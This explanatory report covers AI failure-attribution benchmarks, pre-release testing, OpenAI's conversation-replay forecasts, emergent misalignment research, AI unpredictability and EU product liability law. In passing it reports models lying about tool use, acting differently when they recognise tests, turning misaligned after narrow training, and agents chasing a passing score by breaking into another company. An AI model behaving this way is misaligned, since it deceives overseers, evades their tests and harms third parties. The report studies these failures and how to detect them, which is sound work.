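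Chen and colleagues examined Who&When's 184 failures and concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of them, or about 39, from outputs alone. The experts labeled those runs anyway, so some of the labels may be little better than informed guesses. But missing inputs cannot explain most of the wrong answers, because a method that failed only on those 39 runs would still score 79 percent.

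The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs, including the inputs to each step. The runs come from Captain-Agent, which builds teams of agents, Magentic-One, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Labels identify the agent and step responsible for each failure, except that for SWE-Agent they name a component, such as planning, instead of an agent. GPT-4o was given the correct answer to each question, or the results of the software tests, and could look up the input and output of any step. It named the right agent or component in 65.9 percent of the runs and the right step in 30.3 percent.

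Chen and colleagues then took records away. The metadata here include the agents' settings and the system's design:

| Records available | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The 76 percent improvement that the paper reports for full records is the relative gain from 17 to 30 percent. Removing the metadata lowers the 30 percent figure by 7 points and removing the inputs lowers it by 11, but removing both lowers it by only 13, so the two kinds of record seem to contain some of the same information. An engineer missing one can partly make up for it with the other.

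Letting GPT-4o rerun the system raised the step score only to 33.3 percent, about seven more runs out of 220. When GPT-4o wasn't given the correct answer, the gain was about three runs. Rerunning had helped Anthropic's engineers far more, but this version was limited. GPT-4o proposed up to three suspect steps and wrote down what each should have produced. The software restarted the run at a suspect step with guidance on avoiding the mistake, and the method checked whether the next three steps went as expected.

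Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because many failures came from problems in the system's design, so even a corrected run might not succeed. This is a problem for the idea of a decisive error. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, a step is decisive only if correcting it reliably saves the run, so a run with a badly designed team may have no decisive error.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs, and most of its failures began in the early steps. GPT-4o found the decisive step 52 percent of the time when it was in the last third of a run, 19 percent when it was in the middle third and 8 percent when it was in the first. Late mistakes tend to leave a visible contradiction or a crash, while a bad plan can look sensible until much later.

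### Do experts agree on the cause?

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that models score badly because the benchmarks wrongly treat only one answer as correct. In one of their examples, an analyst who expects the agents to start by searching the web blames one step, while an analyst who is happy for them to start by writing code blames another. Either answer may be reasonable, but a benchmark with a single label marks one of them wrong.

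The MP-Bench benchmark has 289 logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. Three experts independently reviewed every log. For each step, they decided whether it had helped cause the failure, and if so, explained why and described what the agent should have done. They could mark any number of steps.

All three experts marked 16.2 percent of the steps that anyone marked, two marked 27.8 percent and only one marked 56.1 percent. These figures imply that if one expert marked a step, each of the other two had about a 48 percent chance of marking it too. Disagreement between pairs of experts reached about 60 percent, according to In and colleagues.

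TraceElephant's annotators seem to have agreed much better. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is how much the annotators disagreed, and D_e is how much they would have disagreed by chance, given how often they used each label. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. TraceElephant's annotators scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps before they discussed their answers.

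An alpha of 0.64 means that the annotators disagreed 36 percent as often as they would have by chance, not that they agreed on 64 percent of the runs. If two annotators choosing steps by chance would differ on 95 percent of the runs, for example, then the actual annotators differed on about 34 percent. There are fewer agents than steps to choose from, so chance disagreement about the agent might be 65 percent, and an alpha of 0.72 would mean that they differed on about 18 percent of the runs. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because alpha requires at least two people to label the same trace, and Chen and colleagues write that the annotators first divided the traces among themselves.

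The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the experts were answering different questions. Suppose one MP-Bench expert marks step 3, another marks steps 3 and 5, and a third marks steps 3 and 8. Only one of the three marked steps is unanimous, but all three experts might have named step 3 if they had to choose one. TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one step and had a rule for choosing it. A rule to blame the missed check will produce agreement on step 5 even among people who would otherwise have blamed step 3. The annotators' agreement is therefore good evidence that people can apply the rule, but not that the rule is the right one.

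In and colleagues also scored the models on how well they ranked the steps in each log. They ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them and compared this with each model's own ranking, produced from three attempts. The score, called nDCG, gives more credit for steps that more experts marked and for putting those steps near the top. A perfect ranking gets 1. On the short CaptainAgent logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and random ranking scored 0.31. On the longer Magentic-One logs, Claude scored 0.44 and random ranking scored 0.13. A mixture of models from different companies did slightly better, scoring at best 0.82 on the short logs and 0.50 on the longer ones.

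These scores are well above chance for most models, although o3-mini got only 0.39 on the short logs. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, rated most models' explanations between 7 and 8 out of 10 for how well they matched the experts' reasons. In and colleagues conclude that earlier results came from biased evaluation and not from a lack of ability in the models, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They changed the scoring and also tested mostly models newer than GPT-4o, so the comparison with Who&When cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Even with the more forgiving score, the models struggled with long logs.

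Disagreement among experts doesn't seem large enough to explain the low scores on TraceElephant either. If two annotators who follow the same rule choose the same step about two thirds of the time, a model could score well above GPT-4o's 30 percent.

A better test would use the same logs and the same experts for every question. The experts would first mark all the steps they think contributed, then name one step under the earliest-error rule and one under the missed-check rule. Researchers would correct each suspect step and rerun the system many times to see how often it succeeds. If the experts agreed under each rule but chose different steps for the two rules, their dispute would be about what to call the cause. If they disagreed under the same rule, the reruns could show whose chosen step, once corrected, more often led to success. Scoring each expert against the other two, using the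 same method as for the models, would also show how high a score could reasonably be expected from a model.

### The best results by autumn 2026

Newer methods do better than GPT-4o did in 2025. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model list suspicious steps, work out which steps depended on which, and choose a suspect. A second model then estimates how the outcome would have changed if the agents had got that step or its neighbours right. Jin and colleagues' ReCast uses a small network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, to recognise the decisive step from the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads the log.

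This is how often each method found the labelled step on Who&When:

| Method | Model | CaptainAgent logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Step by step | GPT-5 | 27.8% | 13.8% |
| Step by step | GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| DCFA | GPT-5 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| DCFA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0% | 19.0% |
| ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% |

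Better methods helped more than newer models did on the short logs, and both seem to have helped on the long ones. But ReCast's lead over DCFA with GPT-5 amounts to only about five of the 58 Magentic-One logs. DCFA also receives the correct answer to each question, which someone investigating a real failure may not have. None of these tests included the strongest general models of autumn 2026, so the best achievable scores may be higher.

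Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when they use the same benchmark. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna read TraceElephant's Captain-Agent logs with a method called "all at once", and it found 14.9 percent of the failure steps. Chen and colleagues reported 29.4 percent for GPT-4o with a method of the same name. A much newer model is unlikely to be only half as good, so the two groups probably gave their models different information.

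The highest scores come from methods trained and tested on the same collection of failures. ReCast found 91.4 percent of the failure steps in a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other logs from that benchmark. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.3 percent for its method on a collection called TracerTraj, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 32.7 percent and Gemini-3.1-Flash 23.3 percent. When Jin and colleagues tested ASCon on Who&When, it found only 26.3 percent of the failure steps in the CaptainAgent logs and 21.8 percent in the Magentic-One logs.

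An automated pipeline built TracerTraj, partly by inserting faults into runs. Researchers know exactly where an inserted fault is, so they can label it reliably and with little effort. But a method can learn to recognize inserted faults and still miss the mistakes that agents make on their own. The drop in ASCon's score suggests that something like this happens, although differences between the systems and tasks could also contribute.

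DCFA is unusual in having a rule for cases where several errors cause a failure together and correcting any one of them is not enough. Wang and colleagues blame the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of their cases, a Magentic-One run had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the coordinating agent passed them on without checking them at step 9. Wang and colleagues blame step 12, where another agent made up a solution from those definitions and answered "k" instead of the correct character, a backtick.

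That is a sensible choice, since an agent with incomplete information could have asked for more. But DCFA's way of measuring how much a correction matters is questionable. It corrects the steps in order, has a model predict the answer after each correction, and measures how similar the predicted answer's text is to the correct answer's. One wrong answer can resemble the correct answer more than another does, even when its run came no closer to success.

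The order in which steps are corrected also affects which one gets the blame. In the museum example, correcting them from first to last saves the run at step 3, so the checker at step 5 gets no blame. If either of two mistakes would have ruined the run alone, as in the dry forest example, correcting only the first changes nothing. Correcting the second as well saves the run, so the second gets all the blame. Averaging the blame over every order, as the Shapley value does, would avoid this dependence on order.

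### AI and ordinary software outages

Companies would also like AI to find the causes of ordinary outages, such as a website that stops responding. In benchmarks such as OpenRCA, a model gets the logs and performance measurements from a failed service and has to identify which component failed, when and why.

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a more ambitious proposal from Boris Tane, who has started a company to pursue it. Tane wants AI agents to be the first to respond to an outage. They would investigate it, fix what they can and call a person only when they are stuck. He thinks agents can already do most of this work.

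Hochstein expects agents to fix many outages, but he worries about what happens when they can't fix one, don't realise this and keep trying. Their attempts could make the outage worse, and the engineers who eventually step in would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed. They might even have to work against agents that were still making changes. This is a prediction, and Hochstein offers no measurements of how often it would happen, but it follows Perrow's argument that a safeguard can add new ways to fail.

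A model that scores highly on diagnosis would still pose this risk, because it can do damage when it acts on one of its wrong diagnoses. A company could get much of the benefit by letting agents investigate freely but requiring a person to approve changes. This would slow repairs, and for a simple fault at three in the morning, the company might reasonably decide that approval isn't worth the delay.

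Claude has found faults in Anthropic's software, but in those cases it already had exact measurements or the relevant code. In an outage, an investigator often first has to work out which measurements and code matter.

### From test questions to deployed systems

Logs from deployed agents can be far longer than those in the benchmarks. Magentic-One's logs average 33 steps in MP-Bench, while transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face often ran to millions of tokens. Since accuracy on Who&When fell towards zero at around 100 steps, scores on short logs are a poor predictor of accuracy on an incident of that size. Newer methods are more accurate on long logs than earlier ones were, but they still do worse on long logs than on short ones.

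The benchmarks also use only runs that researchers already know failed. A company may not know which of its millions of runs failed, or what the right answer would have been. On TraceElephant, withholding the correct answer lowered GPT-4o's step score from 30.3 to 26.1 percent. The drop is fairly small, but GPT-4o was still told that every run had failed. A method for deployed systems must also avoid reporting a decisive error in a run that succeeded.

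More seriously, the cause may not be a step in the run. The caching fault in Claude Code, for example, was in the software around the model, so a method that has to name a step would have picked one of the model's odd choices instead. A careful reader of the full inputs would have noticed the missing reasoning, but nothing in a single trace would have connected it with the complaints about allowances.

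Unlike the models in these tests, developers of a deployed system can read its code, rerun it as often as their budget allows, and compare hundreds of failures with successful runs. Looking at many runs can help because errors in individual cases can cancel out in a large sample. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures, the web-browsing agent, even though the methods got many individual runs wrong.

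The method's errors can also all favor the same agent. A method that blamed the browsing agent every time would have produced the same main suspect, and an engineer who trusted it would miss any problem with the planner. Before relying on a count of how often each agent is blamed, a developer could break the planner on purpose in some test runs and check that the method starts to blame it.

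## Attempts to predict failures before release

Developers would rather find a dangerous combination of changes before release than attribute a failure afterward, but there are usually too many combinations to test. Four changes to a system can form 11 different groups of two or more. Twenty changes can form 1,048,555, and testing each group for one minute would take about two years.

Most developers test a sample of possible inputs. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The tests therefore rule out higher rates with 95 percent confidence, but a rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. When a model passes every test, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one failure in 100 million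 uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

This calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that someone would recognise a failure. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o did not meet the second assumption, because none of them measured flattery. Attackers deliberately violate the first, and ordinary users can violate it too. If the tests include only short conversations, but 1 percent of real ones are very long and the model fails in half of those, it will fail 500,000 times in 100 million conversations despite passing all 10,000 tests.

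### Most software faults need only a few conditions

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have found good evidence that testing can expose many failures before release, at least in ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each known failure. They examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Most failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Among 109 recalled medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97 percent of the flaws.

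One test can cover many small combinations of settings at once. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible settings. The switches form 120 groups of three, and each group has eight possible settings, so there are 960 three-way settings to check. Each test sets all ten switches, so it checks one setting from each of the 120 groups. Thirteen well-chosen tests cover all 960. If no fault in the system needs more than three switches, those 13 tests will trigger every fault that the full 1,024 would. The reduction is larger for bigger systems. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that 20 inputs with ten values each, which have 10^20 possible settings, need roughly 20,000 tests to cover every combination of four.

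The record of past faults may make software look simpler than it is. The medical study began with 342 recalls, but only 109 of the reports had enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure, and the failures that are hardest to reproduce are probably the ones with poor reports. Faults that need seven conditions would also occur so rarely that few would reach a database. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore does not guarantee that the method will find every defect. The method is also better for testing settings than sequences of events, such as the one that locked up the computer on the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft.

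NASA's Remote Agent was an early AI system that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. According to Kuhn and colleagues, testing all pairs of its inputs found more than 80 percent of two kinds of planning bug, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface.

Combinatorial testing is much harder to apply to a language model, because the model's input is open-ended text. The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t factors grows with v^t, where v is the number of values each factor can take, and NIST advises testers to keep v below about ten. If each word in a prompt counts as a factor with 100,000 possible values, covering every combination of just two words takes at least ten billion tests.

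Testers can instead sort prompts into a few classes, such as topic, tone and length, but then the guarantee depends on how they drew the classes. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes this point about altered pictures and questions. Suppose the picture and the question can each be altered in five ways, at four strengths. A tester who treats the picture and the question as two factors with 20 values each needs 400 tests to cover every pair of values. A tester who separates kind of alteration from strength has four factors and needs only 25 tests to cover every pair, but can miss a failure that occurs only when three of the factors take particular values. Nobody knows in advance which division matches how the model fails. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary, so passing a test once does not show that it will pass again.

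The method should work better on the software and settings around a model. Twelve tests can cover every on/off combination of any three of the eleven lines that xAI's old code added to Grok's instructions. Testers could switch Copilot's features on and off in the same way, but they would see a leak only if they also wrote an email that got past the filters.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

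Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call that chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. An ordinary test records only a pass, but Jones and colleagues measure the probability itself for every prompt in a small sample, then work out how the highest values grow as the sample grows. They rely on a branch of statistics that deals with extreme values, which suggests this rule:

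$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

Only one prompt in n has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or higher. The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten prompts in the sample with the highest elicitation probabilities, then extend the curve to larger n.

In an invented example with a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^-6), and the top 1 in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10^-4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. By the rule, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then produce the failure about once in 460 tries, the worst of 100,000 once in 60, and the worst of a million once in 15. A developer who tried each of the original 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure.

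Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. However, the average error, measured on a log scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for Jones and colleagues' method.

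Most of those tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time. They also forecast whether any of thousands of ordinary system prompts, such as one for a health assistant, would lead a model to choose a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points across all the questions. It was 14 points on questions where no prompt in the sample had led the model to choose such an answer, and those are the questions for which a developer needs a forecast.

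The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the sample, so it fails when users change their habits or attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, but going from a thousand tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They expect the curve to hold that far, though a small error in its slope would make the forecast less accurate the further it is extended. The developer also has to specify which behaviour to forecast before using the method.

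*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure a very small probability for a given prompt with less computation. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its harmful answers, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to write them. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is about one in a million. The estimate could be too low if the original also fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does.

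### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has compared forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, delete the older model's last reply and have the new model replace it. An AI grader measures how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurs in the new replies, and those rates are the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

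The forecasts were good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's usual tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover only disallowed content, such as hate speech. When the real rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), and the usual tests did so in 7 of 13 (54 percent). Forecasting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

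| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts are impressive, but the last was too low by a factor of 21. (In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.) In the last three rows, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a closer forecast. Over all 20 categories, the replays did no better than that assumption. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

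Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved their software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the results. The published rates come from the April version. The March forecasts were the team's only ones for GPT-5.4 made entirely before its release, and they had no statistically significant advantage over either the naive guess or the usual tests.

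Much of the error may be fixable. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again, the rates still differed from those in real use, so the replay setup was distorting the results. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since changed the part of the setup they suspect of causing the distortion.

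Another advantage of replays is that models rarely recognise them as tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations, and the rate for replays was close to the latter. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it, which would make the results misleading however many tests the developer runs.

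Williams and colleagues also searched the replays for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They found in retrospect that this search would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. This was a single success, with a fairly common behaviour that they already knew existed. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds of misbehaviour. By their calculation, this rules out new kinds more common than about 3 in 100,000, assuming the search detects anything that occurs ten times. A new kind could still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million conversations. Comparing the forecast with the result also cannot reveal misbehaviour that the grader fails to recognise, because it would be missing from both.

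A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million replays. The main experiments also replayed one reply at a time and left out business customers and coding agents. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of days of messages between agents, and replaying single replies would not have reproduced it. The team has begun to cover agents by using a second model to imitate the responses of their tools. With access to the original session, the code and records of past responses, the second model imitated the tools well enough that an AI judge picked the imitation as the real one 49.5 percent of the time.

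OpenAI now uses these simulations in its safety review before releases. Outsiders can run a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data.

### Emergent misalignment as a test of foresight

Predicting what a change in training will do to a model is harder. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o and other models behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code after being trained to write code with security holes. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, the retrained GPT-4o gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 percent of the time.

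*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes control experiments in which models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational material. So the insecure code caused misalignment only when there was no innocent reason for writing it. A reviewer who read only the code would have found it hard to tell the harmful insecure-code dataset from the harmless one.

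*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident. This is decent evidence that people who knew the training data well did not foresee the result, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen it.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) soon offered a partial explanation. The researchers broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into thousands of components and looked for ones that could make the model misbehave. The most effective component, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially raising it in the original model produced misaligned answers. On this account, training on bad code strengthens a general tendency to play a bad character, which then also appears outside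 coding. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later showed that retraining also weakens other components. Restoring some of them can make the model behave again, although lowering many of those same components in a healthy model does little harm. The toxic persona therefore contributes to the misalignment but is probably not a root cause.

Other results make the effect look less general than it first seemed:

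- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models learned the intended task before they went bad, so stopping the training early usually avoided the problem and kept more than 90 percent of the performance on the task.
- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) could produce the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.
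- *Position* (2026) trained models on harmless data about unusual tastes. Of the coherent answers to Betley's eight questions, 5.9 percent were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5 percent after training on scatological ones. Another group had reported 4 percent for insecure code.

The last result casts some doubt on the idea that malicious content is what matters, although these rates are far below GPT-4o's 20 percent, and the causes may vary between models. The studies explain a good deal about what happens inside an affected model but much less about which models and datasets will produce the effect.

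Some researchers now try to predict such failures directly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is closer to foresight than an explanation after the fact, but researchers presumably have to see some models become misaligned before they can learn the warning signs. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks more than 5,000 questions about whether a given model will develop a given fault after training on a given dataset, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. The forecasters include general AI models, the target model itself, and a model trained for forecasting. The benchmark can measure foresight properly because forecasters must answer before seeing the result. However, it tells them which faults to consider,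 and Betley and colleagues had no such list.

### Yampolskiy's argument that prediction is impossible

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that better methods will never make sufficiently advanced AI fully predictable. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take towards its goals, even if we know the goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions. They would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

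The proof is reasonable if prediction means working out every decision in one's head. It doesn't cover partial prediction, and Yampolskiy says people may still do better than chance. A weak chess player can foresee many of a champion's moves, such as recapturing a queen. The proof also concerns systems smarter than any person, and none of the failures described so far required such a system.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that says no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem doesn't stop engineers from proving things about a particular program, especially one they have kept simple for that purpose. Nobody has made a large language model simple in this way, so the theorem is a better argument for changing how we build systems than for giving up on checking them.

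*On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that incomprehensibility is a separate claim. Yampolskiy calls a system incomprehensible if people could not fully understand its decisions even with an accurate explanation. An explanation simple enough to follow would have to leave out some of what determined the decision. He also quotes a description of agents that win by strategies people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". This is plausible for some decisions, but checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never have discovered a proof can sometimes verify it line by line, and an incomplete explanation can still be enough to decide whether to allow an action.

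The most important reply is that we can predict a class of outcomes without predicting each action. In the standard example, which Yampolskiy himself gives, the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would play, but they could predict that it would try to win. According to the online encyclopedia Arbital, which he quotes, as a program becomes more intelligent, we should grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final result. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argues that we can rule out futures that would violate the laws of physics. Finally, he cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of simple computer-generated patterns can be predictable even when nobody can predict the details without running the program.

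Yampolskiy answers that countless paths lead to any goal and most of them have harmful side effects. This is the strongest part of his case, and the attack on Hugging Face illustrates it. Anyone could have correctly predicted that OpenAI's agents would try to get a passing score, but that prediction would not have revealed that the agents would break into another company. Knowing a system's goal is reassuring only if every likely way of achieving it is acceptable.

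A limit on what the system can do is more useful because it covers every path to a failure, and using it to make predictions doesn't require understanding a neural network. For example, an assistant with no way to send data out cannot leak a file. If a robotaxi fleet never has more cars on the road than its remote staff can handle at once, a power cut cannot create a long backlog of requests for help.

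Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. Limits of this kind fit that conclusion. They can make a product less useful, and they can fail, as OpenAI's restricted environment did. But engineers can inspect and test the software that enforces a limit much more thoroughly than the model it restricts, particularly if they keep that software small.

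## How courts and EU law assign responsibility when causes are unclear

If an AI product injures someone in a way that no test predicted and no engineer can fully explain, a court must still decide who pays.

In an ordinary product liability case, the injured person (the *claimant*) has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that the maker was careless. With an AI system, the causal link is often the hardest of these to prove. Her expert can take apart a toaster that caught fire, but if a health chatbot gives her dangerous advice, the expert may need to know which version of the model was running, what hidden instructions it received and how the company trained it. She would have to get those records from the company. Even full access may not be enough, since Anthropic's own engineers could not reproduce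 the compiler fault on Sonnet 4.

In a 2017 resolution, the European Parliament pointed out that ordinary liability rules work poorly for robots that learn from experience (cited in Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The EU's main response so far is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985.

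### What the Product Liability Directive changes

Article 4 defines software as a product, so AI systems fall under the same rules as physical goods. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation (Article 5), and only for the damage listed in Article 6: death, injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work.

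So someone who became ill during conversations with a flattering chatbot might have a claim under the directive. A company whose files leaked through a flaw like EchoLeak would not, both because it is a company and because a leak neither destroys nor corrupts data. Hugging Face could not use the directive against OpenAI either, because it is also a company.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product might change by learning after release, its cybersecurity, and the foreseeable effects of other products that people use with it. A maker therefore can't defeat a claim that its product was unsafe when used with another just by showing that it works well alone.

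Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a log of several million tokens.

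According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany's version of the rules also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, such as a supplier or a market regulator. An independent expert can examine sensitive material such as source code or training data, and the opposing side sees it only through its lawyers. But third parties may refuse to reveal their own trade secrets. If a small company builds a product on another company's AI model, the claimant might need information that the other company can withhold.

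Article 10 keeps the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove defect, damage and causal link. It then lists situations in which the court must presume one or more of them:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect |
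| She shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect |
| She has established a defect, and the damage is typical of it | Causal link |
| Technical complexity, for example, makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and she shows that a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The presumption in the last row is the most important for AI. The directive does not define "likely". The presumption may add little in countries where civil courts already decide for the side that is more probably right. It should matter more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced.

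The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with logs showing that the product worked properly or evidence that something else caused the injury. Pointing out that other causes were possible would presumably not be enough, because the last presumption exists for cases where the claimant cannot rule them out.

A company can also escape liability under Article 11 by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. A company that calls its failure unforeseeable can't use this defence if it means only that it didn't know about the defect or that the wrong people knew. The relevant period includes the time when the company could still update the product, so a software maker may not be able to rely on what was unknown at launch. It also can't argue that the defect arose after release if the cause was its own update or its failure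 to provide a necessary safety update.

Other people's mistakes and attacks do not reduce what the maker owes the victim (Article 13). Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) applies this rule to a hacker who exploits a vulnerability in a defective product. However, a court could reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, for example if a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg did.

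The directive's time limits could bar claims over latent faults. A claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if a personal injury was slow to appear. If a hidden defect first injures someone in the eleventh year, and the injury is apparent immediately, she has no claim under the directive unless a substantial modification restarted the ten-year period.

### Two components that failed only together

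Suppose a company sells a talking pill dispenser that asks the user each evening whether she has taken her pill. One supplier wrote the speech software, which sends a blank when it can't make out an answer. Another wrote the scheduling software, which treats a blank as "no" and releases a pill. Anna, a user with a poor memory, mumbles that she has taken hers. The dispenser releases another, she takes it, and the double dose puts her in hospital.

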